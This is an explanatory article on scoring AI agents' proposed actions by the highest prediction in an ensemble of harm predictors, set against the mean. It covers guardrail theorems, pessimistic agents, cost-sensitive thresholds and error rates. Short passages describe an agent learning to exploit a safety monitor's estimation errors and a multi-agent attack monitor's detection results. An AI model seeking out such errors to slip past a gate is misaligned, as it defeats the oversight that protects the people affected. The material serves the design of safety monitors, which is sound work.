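# The maximum over an ensemble of predictors as a risk score: the harms it catches and the false alarms it raises

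## The score, the alternatives and the decision it serves

The maximum over an ensemble of predictors is a risk score for actions. Several models each predict how much loss or harm an action would cause, and the highest prediction becomes its score. This method is one of several safeguards for machines that act without a person approving each step, such as robots and software agents. The usual alternative is to average the same predictions. Taking the maximum protects against a hazard that only one model predicts, but it also raises an alarm whenever one model overestimates the harm. The practical question is whether the maximum achieves anything that an average with a lower alarm threshold would not.

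### The gate and its two errors

*CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phone apps, illustrates the basic arrangement. The agent proposes an action based on the user's goal, the current screenshot and the recent history. A separate model gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action; otherwise, the system abstains.

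Such a gate can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. It also reduces coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts.

The harm rate depends on which actions are counted in the denominator. *CORA* divides the number of harmful executed actions by the number of all proposals, while *CASEL* (2026), a control scheme for agents that use software tools, divides it by the number of executed actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, the gate lets 100 through, and 2 of those do harm. The harm rate is 0.2% by *CORA*'s measure and 2% by *CASEL*'s. A gate that lets very few actions through will look safe by *CORA*'s measure even if its scores are poor.

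Blocking is also only one possible intervention. In *CASEL*, an intervention such as an extra check leaves a fraction γ of the expected harm r, and it is worth making when the harm it removes, (1 − γ)r, exceeds its cost. An outright block is the case where γ is zero. Doing nothing can also cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that compares the predicted harm of answering with that of abstaining. It measures both in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer when the harm of answering exceeds the harm of abstaining by more than a threshold. Withholding can trigger a safe fallback.

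### Members and their disagreement

A predictor is one model that estimates an action's loss, cost or probability of harm. An ensemble is several predictors, called members, for the same task. If the members were identical, their maximum would equal their mean, so developers make them differ by starting the networks from different random weights, training them on different resamples of the data, or giving them different architectures.

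Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that random starting weights and a random ordering of the data were enough for an ensemble to perform well. Training each network on a resample of the data made their results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network learns from less data. They recommended five networks as a default and averaged the networks' predictions.

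The ensemble's members can be theories of how the world works instead of neural networks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give each theory a weight that reflects how well it fits the data. They keep the theories that remain plausible given the data, and reject an action when the highest harm probability among them exceeds a threshold. For comparison, they also build a guardrail from the weighted average of the harm probabilities over all the theories.

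Disagreement is the spread of the members' predictions for one action. It is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge rather than from chance in the outcome. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary can settle only the second. They also borrow an example in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give a best estimate of 20% based on little data.

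Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the agent must decide immediately. The source becomes relevant when the agent can refuse, wait or gather more information, and a gate can usually do at least one of these.

Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, as the textbook account says, depends on where the data come from. In his construction, a hidden bit determines the outcome in one region, but every training example comes from another region, where outcomes are coin flips. A single observation from the first region reveals the bit, but no number of further examples from the training region gives any information about it. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measurement for language-model agents, points out that the boundary between epistemic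 uncertainty and chance also shifts with the definitions and the class of models one chooses.

A result from Young applies more directly to ensembles. When the training objective fully determines the prediction, disagreement can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains. When networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and its scale depends on the developer's settings. Both cases are idealised, and practice lies somewhere between them. Still, a lone high prediction may come from a real gap in knowledge or from an accident of training, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

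### Four scores

Write p₁, …, pₙ for the members' predicted losses for one action. Four ways of combining them recur.

- The maximum score is max(p₁, …, pₙ).
- The mean score is m = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- The mean-plus-deviation score is m + k·s, where s is the members' standard deviation, √[Σ(pᵢ − m)²/n], and k is a multiple that the designer chooses.
- The upper-quantile score at level q is the smallest of the predictions that at least a fraction q of the members do not exceed.

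These are closer relatives than they look. With five members, any quantile level above 0.8 simply returns the maximum. And the highest of n predictions never lies more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above their mean, so with five members a mean-plus-deviation score with k = 2 is always at least as high as the maximum. (Adding members can raise the maximum but never lower it, which affects both kinds of error.)

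The scale on which one adds the deviation matters a good deal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) estimated collision probabilities for a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car. They computed the mean and deviation of the networks' raw outputs before applying the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. That function is almost flat near its ends, so raw outputs that differ widely but are all strongly negative become probabilities close to zero, and a deviation computed after the conversion would be small. The maximum avoids this choice of scale because an increasing function doesn't change which prediction is highest.

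A quantile can be taken over ensemble members or over outcomes, and *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) does both. Its flagging score is an upper quantile of the loss itself, a level that the actual loss should exceed only with some small probability α. The score therefore reflects randomness in the outcome as well as uncertainty about the model. One version also takes a quantile over many plausible fits of the loss model, and shifts it towards the pessimistic fits where training examples are sparse. At its extreme, this shift gives the maximum rule, which uses, for each level of loss, the fit that assigns the greatest chance of exceeding it.

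A maximum over uncertainties measures doubt rather than predicted loss. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a ransomware detector with one component for meaning and one for behaviour, takes the larger of the two components' uncertainties so that doubt in either one restrains automatic action. If five ensemble members all predict a 0.90 probability of harm, their disagreement is zero but their maximum risk score is 0.90.

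Many systems predict reward instead of loss, so the cautious choice is the smallest predicted reward. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained simulated robots to undo their own actions. Before the robot acts, an ensemble estimates the value of the position it would have to recover from, and the robot abandons the action if that value is too low. Their "pessimistic" rule aborts when the smallest estimate falls below a limit Q_min. In the simplest case, with a reward of 1 for a successful recovery and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of recovering, so the rule aborts when the largest predicted probability of getting stuck exceeds 1 − Q_min. They also define a "realist" rule that uses the mean, and an "optimistic" one that aborts only when every estimate is too low.

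### Three actions, five members

This example uses an ensemble of five members, each predicting a probability of harm, and a threshold of 0.20. The last column shows the upper quantile at level 0.8, which here is the second-highest prediction.

| Action | Members' predictions | Mean | Maximum | Mean + 1 deviation | 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.028 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.03 |
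| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.60, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.132 | 0.60 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.15, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.17 | 0.160 | 0.18 | 0.174 | 0.17 |

The mean flags nothing and ranks C as the riskiest action. The maximum flags B alone and ranks it well above C.

Lowering the threshold on the mean cannot replace the maximum here. B's mean is 0.132 and C's is 0.160, so any threshold low enough to flag B also flags C. The maximum flags B but not C at any threshold from 0.18 up to just below 0.60. A threshold only sets where to cut the ranked list of actions, and the two scores rank the actions differently. When they rank actions in the same order, the maximum adds nothing, because a suitable threshold on the mean produces the same decisions.

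Of the other two scores, the mean plus one deviation agrees with the maximum about B. The 0.8 quantile discards the one high prediction and makes B the safest of the three actions, safer even than A. Adding the deviation on the raw scale, as Kahn and colleagues did, gives 0.193 for B and 0.174 for C, so B still scores highest but falls just below the threshold.

This doesn't show that B is dangerous. If the third member is right, the mean lets through an action with a 60% chance of harm, but if it is wrong, the maximum stops an action about as safe as A.

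### What unequal costs justify

People often defend a cautious score by pointing out that a miss is far worse than a false alarm. That is usually true, and decision theory has a standard way of taking it into account. Let a miss cost L and a false alarm cost c, let correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability that the action is harmful. Allowing the action costs pL on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p)c. Blocking is cheaper when

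(1 − p)c < pL, that is, when p > c/(c + L).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in this form and credits the reasoning to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.50. The example's threshold of 0.20 corresponds to a miss that costs four times as much as a false alarm, and a miss 99 times as costly would lower the threshold to 0.01. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives an example in which unequal costs alone move the threshold to 1/4, which corresponds to a miss that costs three times as much as a false alarm.

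The threshold can also vary from action to action. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a transaction gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. These payoffs imply that the bank should refuse a $100 transaction once the probability of fraud exceeds about 15.5%, and a $1,000 transaction once it exceeds about 3.8%, so it will refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate.

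The rule needs a real probability, which a model's output may not be. *Look Before You Restore* (2026), which predicts whether an image-restoration step will do harm, warns that its uncalibrated score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% harm rate. The cut-offs chosen to meet a 25% harm target fell between 0.46 and 0.66 in four of five data splits, and the fifth had no acceptable cut-off. Calibration corrects the numbers, but common methods don't change their order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) notes this of temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw outputs by a constant factor. For a score that ranks well but reads too high or too low, Elkan suggests finding the threshold empirically. A fair comparison of the mean and the maximum therefore gives each score its own threshold.

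If the five members are equally credible, the probability of harm is their mean. The cost rule then blocks C once a miss is more than 5.25 times as bad as a false alarm, B once it is more than about 6.6 times as bad, and A only at about 35 times. However bad misses are, the rule never blocks B without also blocking C. If misses are worse than false alarms, the threshold on the mean should be lower, but that is no reason to switch to the maximum. Putting the maximum into the same formula would count caution twice, once in the weight given to misses and again in the choice of the most alarming member. Blocking B while allowing C requires a reason to distrust the mean.

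## When the highest prediction bounds the true risk

Under some conditions, a low maximum means that an action's risk is acceptable whichever member of the ensemble turns out to be correct. A low mean doesn't guarantee this, although the mean is the best estimate of the risk if the weights on the members are right. This is the main theoretical argument for using the maximum.

In their 2024 work on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues explain the argument with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm with equal weights and the correct member is in the minority, the others can outvote a true warning. The highest prediction can't be lower than the correct member's, because that prediction is one of those compared. The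 correct member predicts the true risk, so if the highest prediction is below the threshold, the true risk is too.

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.20, action C is acceptable whichever of the five members is right, since none predicts harm above 0.18, but action B is acceptable only if the third member is wrong. This is a reason to block B and allow C, which no threshold on the mean can do. The argument assumes only that, for the action in question, at least one member predicts at least as much harm as there really is.

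### How much weight the true theory can lose

A real ensemble could have infinitely many theories, and for any action, some theory will predict disaster. The maximum is useful only if the designer can discard implausible theories without discarding the true one. Bengio and colleagues do this with Bayesian weights. They give each theory on a countable list a prior weight. After each observation, they multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The true theory must be on the list with a prior weight above zero.

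The easy case is when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The weight of the true theory then tends to 1, and from some point on, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The theorem doesn't specify when that point arrives. Once the true theory has nearly all the weight, the weighted average is also close to the true risk.

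An agent's own actions usually affect what it observes, so its observations are not independent draws. In this harder case the true theory may never come to dominate, but it is unlikely to lose much of its weight. Let w be its current weight, q(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and M(z) the weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to z. After the observation, its weight is w·q(z)/M(z), and the inverse of its weight is M(z)/(w·q(z)). Since z really does occur with probability q(z), the expected value of the new inverse is

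Σ q(z) · M(z)/(w·q(z)) = Σ M(z)/w ≤ 1/w,

where the sum runs over the observations that the true theory considers possible. So the inverse weight does not increase on average. Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.9, and both the true theory and the rival start with a weight of 0.5. Heads lowers the true theory's weight to 0.357, with an inverse of 2.8. Tails raises it to 0.833, with an inverse of 1.2. The average of 2.8 and 1.2 is 2, the same as the starting inverse.

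By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that such a process, a non-negative supermartingale, ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the process to a share whose price does not rise on average. If the share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its current price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so no better general limit exists.

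### The plausible set and its bound

The plausible set contains the theories that the data have not made too improbable. To build it, one ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Suppose five theories have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and α is 0.1. The third theory needs a weight of at least 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.092 and has 0.12, so it stays. The fourth needs 0.097 but has only 0.05, and the fifth needs 0.1 but has only 0.03, so the set excludes both. If α is 1, the set contains only the leading theory, and smaller values admit more theories.

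The total in this rule never exceeds 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α is certain to be in the set. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the limit from Ville's inequality keeps the true theory in the set. This gives the main result: with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the plausible set.

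The failure probability δ covers all actions together. It is the chance that the true theory ever drops out of the set, and while the theory remains, the bound holds for every action. An agent can therefore search a million options for one that passes without weakening the guarantee. If the error rate applied to each action separately, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would grow as the agent checked more options.

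α is hard to choose because the designer must set it below δ times the prior weight of the true theory without knowing which theory that is. With 1,000 theories of equal prior weight and δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.00005. At that setting, every theory begins inside the set, and none can leave until its weight falls below a twentieth of its starting value. Until then, a single theory can block an action that is safe according to the other 999. When the researchers tested their guardrail in a simulated game, very small values of α made it reject almost every action.

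Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't use the plausible set. It takes the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm over all theories, then divides by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With the figures used above, 0.05 and 0.01, the divisor is 0.0005. If the largest product comes from a theory with half the posterior weight and a 1% predicted chance of harm, the bound is 0.5 × 0.01/0.0005 = 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The maximum over the plausible set can't exceed 1, because it is itself one of the predicted probabilities, but they expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior weights alone.

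The mean could offer the same guarantee, but only with a much lower threshold. The weighted mean is at least the true theory's weight times the true risk. That weight probably never falls below 0.0005 in the example, so the true risk is at most the mean divided by 0.0005. Keeping the true risk below 0.20 would therefore require a threshold of 0.0001 on the mean. A higher threshold could fail if only the true theory predicts harm from an action when that theory's weight is at its minimum. But a threshold of 0.0001 would block almost every action, including one to which every theory gives a 1% chance of harm, even though the maximum easily allows it.

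### Answering only where all hypotheses agree

A similar rule appears in research on classifiers that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between such a classifier's error rate and its coverage when the labels contain no noise and some hypothesis in the chosen class is exactly right. The classifier keeps every hypothesis that fits all the training data and answers only where they all agree. The correct hypothesis is among them, so its answers are never wrong.

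Suppose a substance is harmful above some unknown dose, and tests have shown that 20 milligrams is safe and 50 is harmful. Every cut-off between 20 and 50 fits the data. The classifier labels doses up to 20 as safe and doses from 50 upwards as harmful, and reports anything in between as unknown. A maximum gate differs only in flagging the doses in between as harmful.

When members give only yes-or-no answers, the maximum has no advantage over the mean. If one member out of five predicts harm, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.2. A gate that flags any action with a mean of at least 0.2 therefore flags the same actions as a gate that requires a maximum of 1. The two scores can rank actions differently only when members give degrees of risk.

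The classifier's coverage depends on how rich the class of hypotheses is. If the class contains every possible way of labelling the inputs, then for any new input, some hypothesis that fits the data labels it "safe" and another labels it "harmful", so the classifier can answer only for inputs it has already seen. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right. They showed that, under a condition on the losses, a classifier can match the best hypothesis in the class wherever it answers. This guarantee is weaker because the best hypothesis may make mistakes. The region in which the classifier abstains shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on how widely near-best hypotheses disagree. The exact method is computationally hard, so they approximated it with a heuristic.

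### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use a plausible set for planning rather than for checking proposals. Their idealised agent ranks models of the world by posterior weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a fraction β of the total. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest, which is the maximum rule applied to reward. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

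Such an agent would rarely try anything new, because some plausible model will usually predict a poor result. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a human or an existing safe policy. At each step the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate the reward of acting as the mentor would. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

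If the true world and the mentor's real policy are both among the models considered, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Pessimism stops reducing the agent's performance in the long run because all the top-ranked models come to predict the true consequences of the policy the agent actually follows. These results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general.

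For any event that has never happened and belongs to a chosen class of computational complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs and gives no reward from then on. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the copy from the real world, so the data never count against it. If the pessimism parameter β is high enough, the set of plausible models includes the copy, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another action or asks the mentor. This holds even if nobody has described the event in advance or recognised it as bad.

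The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the safety property fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires β to be 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the bound is 50,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model and the copies gain weight before the agent takes over.

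The copy would barely affect an agent that averaged over the same models, since a model with one millionth of the weight changes an expected reward by at most one millionth. But such models determine a pessimistic agent's decision, whether the unprecedented event is catastrophic or harmless. The agent can't tell which, so it must rely on the mentor to try new things first.

### The case for averaging

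If the weights are correct, an action's probability of harm is the weighted mean of the predictions. The expected losses from allowing and blocking the action depend only on that probability, so deciding by this mean minimizes expected loss. A rule that also depends on the highest prediction will sometimes choose the option with the higher expected loss.

Suppose there are 100 actions like B, with a mean risk of 0.132, and that a miss has a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1. Allowing them all causes 13.2 harms on average, for a loss of 52.8. Blocking them all, as the maximum does, raises 86.8 false alarms on average, for a loss of 86.8, which is 34 higher. Blocking protects against the possibility that the third member is right about all of these actions, but the mean already accounts for that possibility by giving the member a fifth of the weight.

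Defenders of the maximum argue that nobody has good reason to trust the weights, because a posterior depends on its prior and the data cannot distinguish between some theories. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories of harm, one about whether harm has occurred and the other about whether the system has recorded it. While the recorder works properly, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays where the designer set it. The mean risk of an action that would disable the recorder and then cause harm therefore depends on a ratio that no evidence has tested. If α is small enough, both theories stay in the plausible set, and the maximum uses the higher of their two predictions.

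A designer can sometimes easily calculate how wrong the weights would have to be for the weighted mean to reach the threshold of 0.20. For action B, the third member predicts 0.60 and the others average 0.015, so the mean reaches the threshold once the third member has about 32% of the weight, rather than the 20% it has under equal weights. A designer who can't rule out 32% has a reason to block B. No reweighting can bring the mean for C above 0.18, which is below the threshold.

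Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and one rule for handling it is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed choosing the statistical procedure with the smallest maximum expected loss across all possible states of the world. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a similar rule from axioms about preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). The standard axioms require that mixing each of two options with a third leave their ranking unchanged, but Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option has a guaranteed payoff. They also required that hedging between two equally good options never be worse than choosing either one. Someone whose preferences meet their axioms behaves as if holding a set of probability distributions and judging each option by its lowest expected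 utility in that set.

The worst-case rule fits a common pattern of choice that no single probability can explain. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. Both choices are sensible under the worst-case rule. Red has a 1/3 chance of winning, while black might have none. "Black or yellow" is certain to have a 2/3 chance, while "red or yellow" might have only 1/3.

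The worst-case rule does not fully support a maximum gate, because blocking also has a worst case. The member that gives B a risk of 0.01 implies a 99% chance that blocking it is a false alarm. If misses and false alarms each carry a loss of 1, the worst expected loss is 0.60 for allowing B and 0.99 for blocking it, so the rule allows B. A gate that compares the maximum with the equal-loss threshold of 0.50 blocks it. If a miss carries four times the loss of a false alarm, the rule and the gate agree on all three actions in the example. They disagree when the loss from false alarms is relatively high, because the gate ignores the worst case for blocking.

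A maximum over theories uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, so it avoids two objections to rules that guard against the worst possible outcome. Cohen and Hutter report that Gaskett (2003) found, in experiments with learning agents, that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. John Harsanyi raised an objection to maximin reasoning that many people find decisive, which is that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would refuse a much better job in another city because the plane might crash on the way. Under a maximum over theories, the flight is acceptable if every plausible theory gives a crash a very low probability.

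Other objections apply to a maximum over theories. The rule does not account for how much support the highest prediction has, so an action scores 0.60 whether all five members predict that risk or one does and the rest predict less. The cutoff for the plausible set is also abrupt. In the example with α at 0.1, the third-ranked theory could block any action if its weight were 0.093 but would have no influence if its weight were 0.088.

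Free information can make the worst-case rule more cautious whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose an action does harm if a fair coin lands heads, so its risk is 0.50, and the gate's threshold is 0.60. A second coin has an unknown bias. Someone tosses both coins and reveals only whether they match. If they match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's unknown chance of heads. If they differ, it equals the second coin's unknown chance of tails. Either way, the risk could now be anything between 0 and 1, so the worst case exceeds the threshold and the gate blocks an action it would have allowed before the reveal. A person following this rule would pay to avoid learning whether the coins match. An averaging agent with a fixed prior never has this reason to avoid free information.

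The choice between the mean and the maximum depends mostly on where the weights come from. If they come from long experience with similar cases, as in credit-card fraud, ignoring them wastes information. If they are a designer's guess about theories that no data have yet distinguished, the mean is no more reliable than that guess. The maximum is less sensitive to the exact weights, though the designer still has to choose the list of theories and α.

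### Where the guarantee fails

The theorems fail if the true theory is not on the list. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories, one giving heads a probability p above 1/2 and the other giving it 1 − p. Neither is true, and the evidence for one over the other keeps rising and falling without settling. If p is 0.9 and heads means harm, each toss multiplies the odds by 9 in favor of one theory or the other. After four more tails than heads, the theory that predicts 0.9 has a weight of about 0.00015, so it drops out of the plausible set when α is 0.001. The maximum over the set is then 0.1, although the true risk is 0.5. A fair coin will repeatedly produce such an excess of tails, and nothing in the calculation shows that the bound has failed.

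With independent data, the posterior settles on the theories that best predict observations in general. A theory can predict ordinary events almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a rare hazard.

A few trained networks are much further from what the theorems assume. Five networks trained from different random initializations have no prior or posterior weights, and nobody expects one of them to match the truth exactly. The committee argument still works for any action on which at least one of them predicts enough harm. But all five learn from the same data, and if the hazard is missing from those data, all five may predict too little harm. As Young's results showed, their disagreement can then vanish while the real uncertainty remains.

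Even if the networks were true random draws from a posterior, five would be far too few. The chance that five draws include a theory with 5% of the weight is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 draws. The plausible set in the earlier example includes theories with weights as low as 0.0005, and finding one of those with the same confidence would take about 6,000 draws. Applying the theorems therefore requires a deliberate search for the most alarming theory that is still plausible. Bengio and colleagues list that search among their open problems and suggest training a neural network to help with it.

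They list two more problems that affect ensembles directly. One is that nothing limits overcaution, since some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The other is that a learned estimator makes errors, and an agent that proposes actions may learn to find them. An exact bound holds no matter how many actions an agent tries, but an approximate one does not. An agent that searches widely will tend to find actions whose risk every member underestimates.

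### Comparing harm with the harm of abstaining

The 2026 guardrail from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues compares the harm of answering with that of abstaining. It uses a single predictor that approximates the weighted average over all theories, rather than the maximum. Suppose that blocking each of the three example actions leaves a 1% chance of harm. Allowing the action then raises the log-odds of harm by 1.05 for A, 2.71 for B and 2.94 for C. This score ranks the actions as the mean does because all three have the same alternative. The order can change when the alternatives differ. If blocking B left a 15% chance of harm because someone needed the action, allowing B would be safer, but a gate based only on the action's maximum predicted risk would not account for this.

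Bengio and colleagues make this design cautious by recommending a threshold low enough to allow for errors in the estimate. If the definition of harm is ambiguous and the action is dangerous under one reading, the predicted harm also rises, but only in proportion to that reading's weight. A maximum over readings would use the dangerous reading's prediction in full, whatever its weight.

A separate limit covers the whole deployment, because many small increases in risk can add up. If 30 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases accumulated, a 1% risk would become about 17%, even though every answer would have passed a per-answer threshold of 0.2.

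The safety argument for this guardrail also addresses a different danger, that training produces a predictor that systematically hides harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that few possible predictors do this, and that their training method gives no signal that favours those few. The argument does not cover errors caused by too little data. It also measures safety against the posterior, which leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. The committee argument addresses this last problem, in which a true warning carries too little weight.

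The comparison also assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice, which is true when an unanswered question leads to inaction. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstaining carries its own risk.

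## How the maximum changes misses and false alarms

The theorems on the plausible set bound how often a harmful action gets past the gate, but not how many harmless actions the gate stops. For a finite ensemble, elementary probability gives both error rates. A gate on the maximum raises an alarm exactly when at least one member's prediction exceeds the threshold.

### Members that err independently

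Suppose each of N members flags a harmless action with probability a and misses a harmful one with probability b, and their errors are independent. All N stay silent on a harmless action with probability (1 − a)^N, so

false-alarm rate of the maximum = 1 − (1 − a)^N.

The gate misses a harmful action only when every member misses it, so

miss rate of the maximum = b^N.

If a is 5%, five members raise false alarms on 22.6% of harmless actions, and ten members on 40.1%. Statisticians meet the same problem when they test many hypotheses at once, and *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data* derives 0.40 for ten independent tests at the 5% level. If b is 30%, five members together miss 0.24% of harmful actions.

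*An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) considers the same rule for detecting ships by satellite radar. If each of ten trials detects a ship with probability 0.369, at least one detects it with probability 0.99. The rule also multiplies a small false-alarm rate by about ten.

A designer can restore the original false-alarm rate by raising each member's threshold for flagging an action. To keep the gate at 5%, five independent members may each flag only 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or 1.02%, of harmless actions. If the scores follow normal distributions, a member that used to miss 30% of harmful actions now misses 56%, and the gate misses 5.5% instead of 0.24%. One member alone misses 30% at the same 5% false-alarm rate, so the ensemble keeps most of its reduction in misses. Averaging the five members' scores might have reduced misses further.

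### Members that share errors

If all the members are copies of one model, the gate has the same error rates as a single member, a and b. Real ensembles usually lie between this case and independence. The table below gives the gate's error rates for five members, each with 5% false alarms and 30% misses, when their scores are normally distributed with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between scores | False alarms | Misses |
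|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 0.24% |
| 0.2 | 20.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 16.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.4% | 18% |
| 1 | 5% | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the independence formula overstates false alarms by about a third but understates misses by a factor of more than 20. A designer who multiplies miss rates together will therefore expect the gate to miss far fewer harms than it does, although five members together still miss far fewer than a single member.

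With few members, the false-alarm rate is a concave function of the correlation between them, so it falls slowly over most of the range and steeply near 1. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, found this pattern in simulations of multiple tests, and showed that the curve becomes convex as the number of tests grows without limit. Moderate correlation therefore lowers the rate more when there are many tests. Dey (2021), in *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, simulated 500 tests with a cut-off that limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The actual chance was about 4.5% at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.0% at 0.5.

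In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) measured misses and false alarms for a monitor that flags a message when any of its detectors does. They tested it on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 benign messages. Four text-matching rules alone flagged 10.0% of the benign messages and missed 74.0% of the attacks. A language model, Gemma 4 12B, alone flagged 11.4% and missed 16.2%. If their errors had been independent, the combination would have flagged 20.3% of benign messages and missed 12.0% of attacks. It actually flagged 16.8% of benign messages. It missed 16.2% of attacks, the same as Gemma alone, because Gemma caught every attack that the rules caught.

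Adding the rules and a check on the sender's behaviour to a more conservative model, Qwen3 8B, raised the share of attacks caught from 43.4% to 55.2% and false alarms from 2.2% to 11.6%. Gosmar and Dahl also tried lowering Qwen3's own thresholds, choosing the new setting on half of the messages and testing it on the other half. On the test half, the model's detection rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and its false alarms from 1.6% to 4.1%. Lowering the thresholds of one detector therefore improved detection more than adding detectors did, and added fewer false alarms. The test is difficult for the rules, however, because many benign messages were designed to contain the phrases that the rules match.

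Detectors can also catch more together than they would if their misses were independent. On 50 adversarial conversations of several turns, the rules caught 23 and the behavioural check caught 40. If their misses were independent, the two together would have caught about 45, but they caught all 50. The rules caught attacks in which the sender's identity changed, and the behavioural check caught repeated probing and bursts of messages. On 50 benign conversations, all 25 false alarms came from the behavioural check, so adding the rules to it produced no more false alarms.

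### How independent are models in practice?

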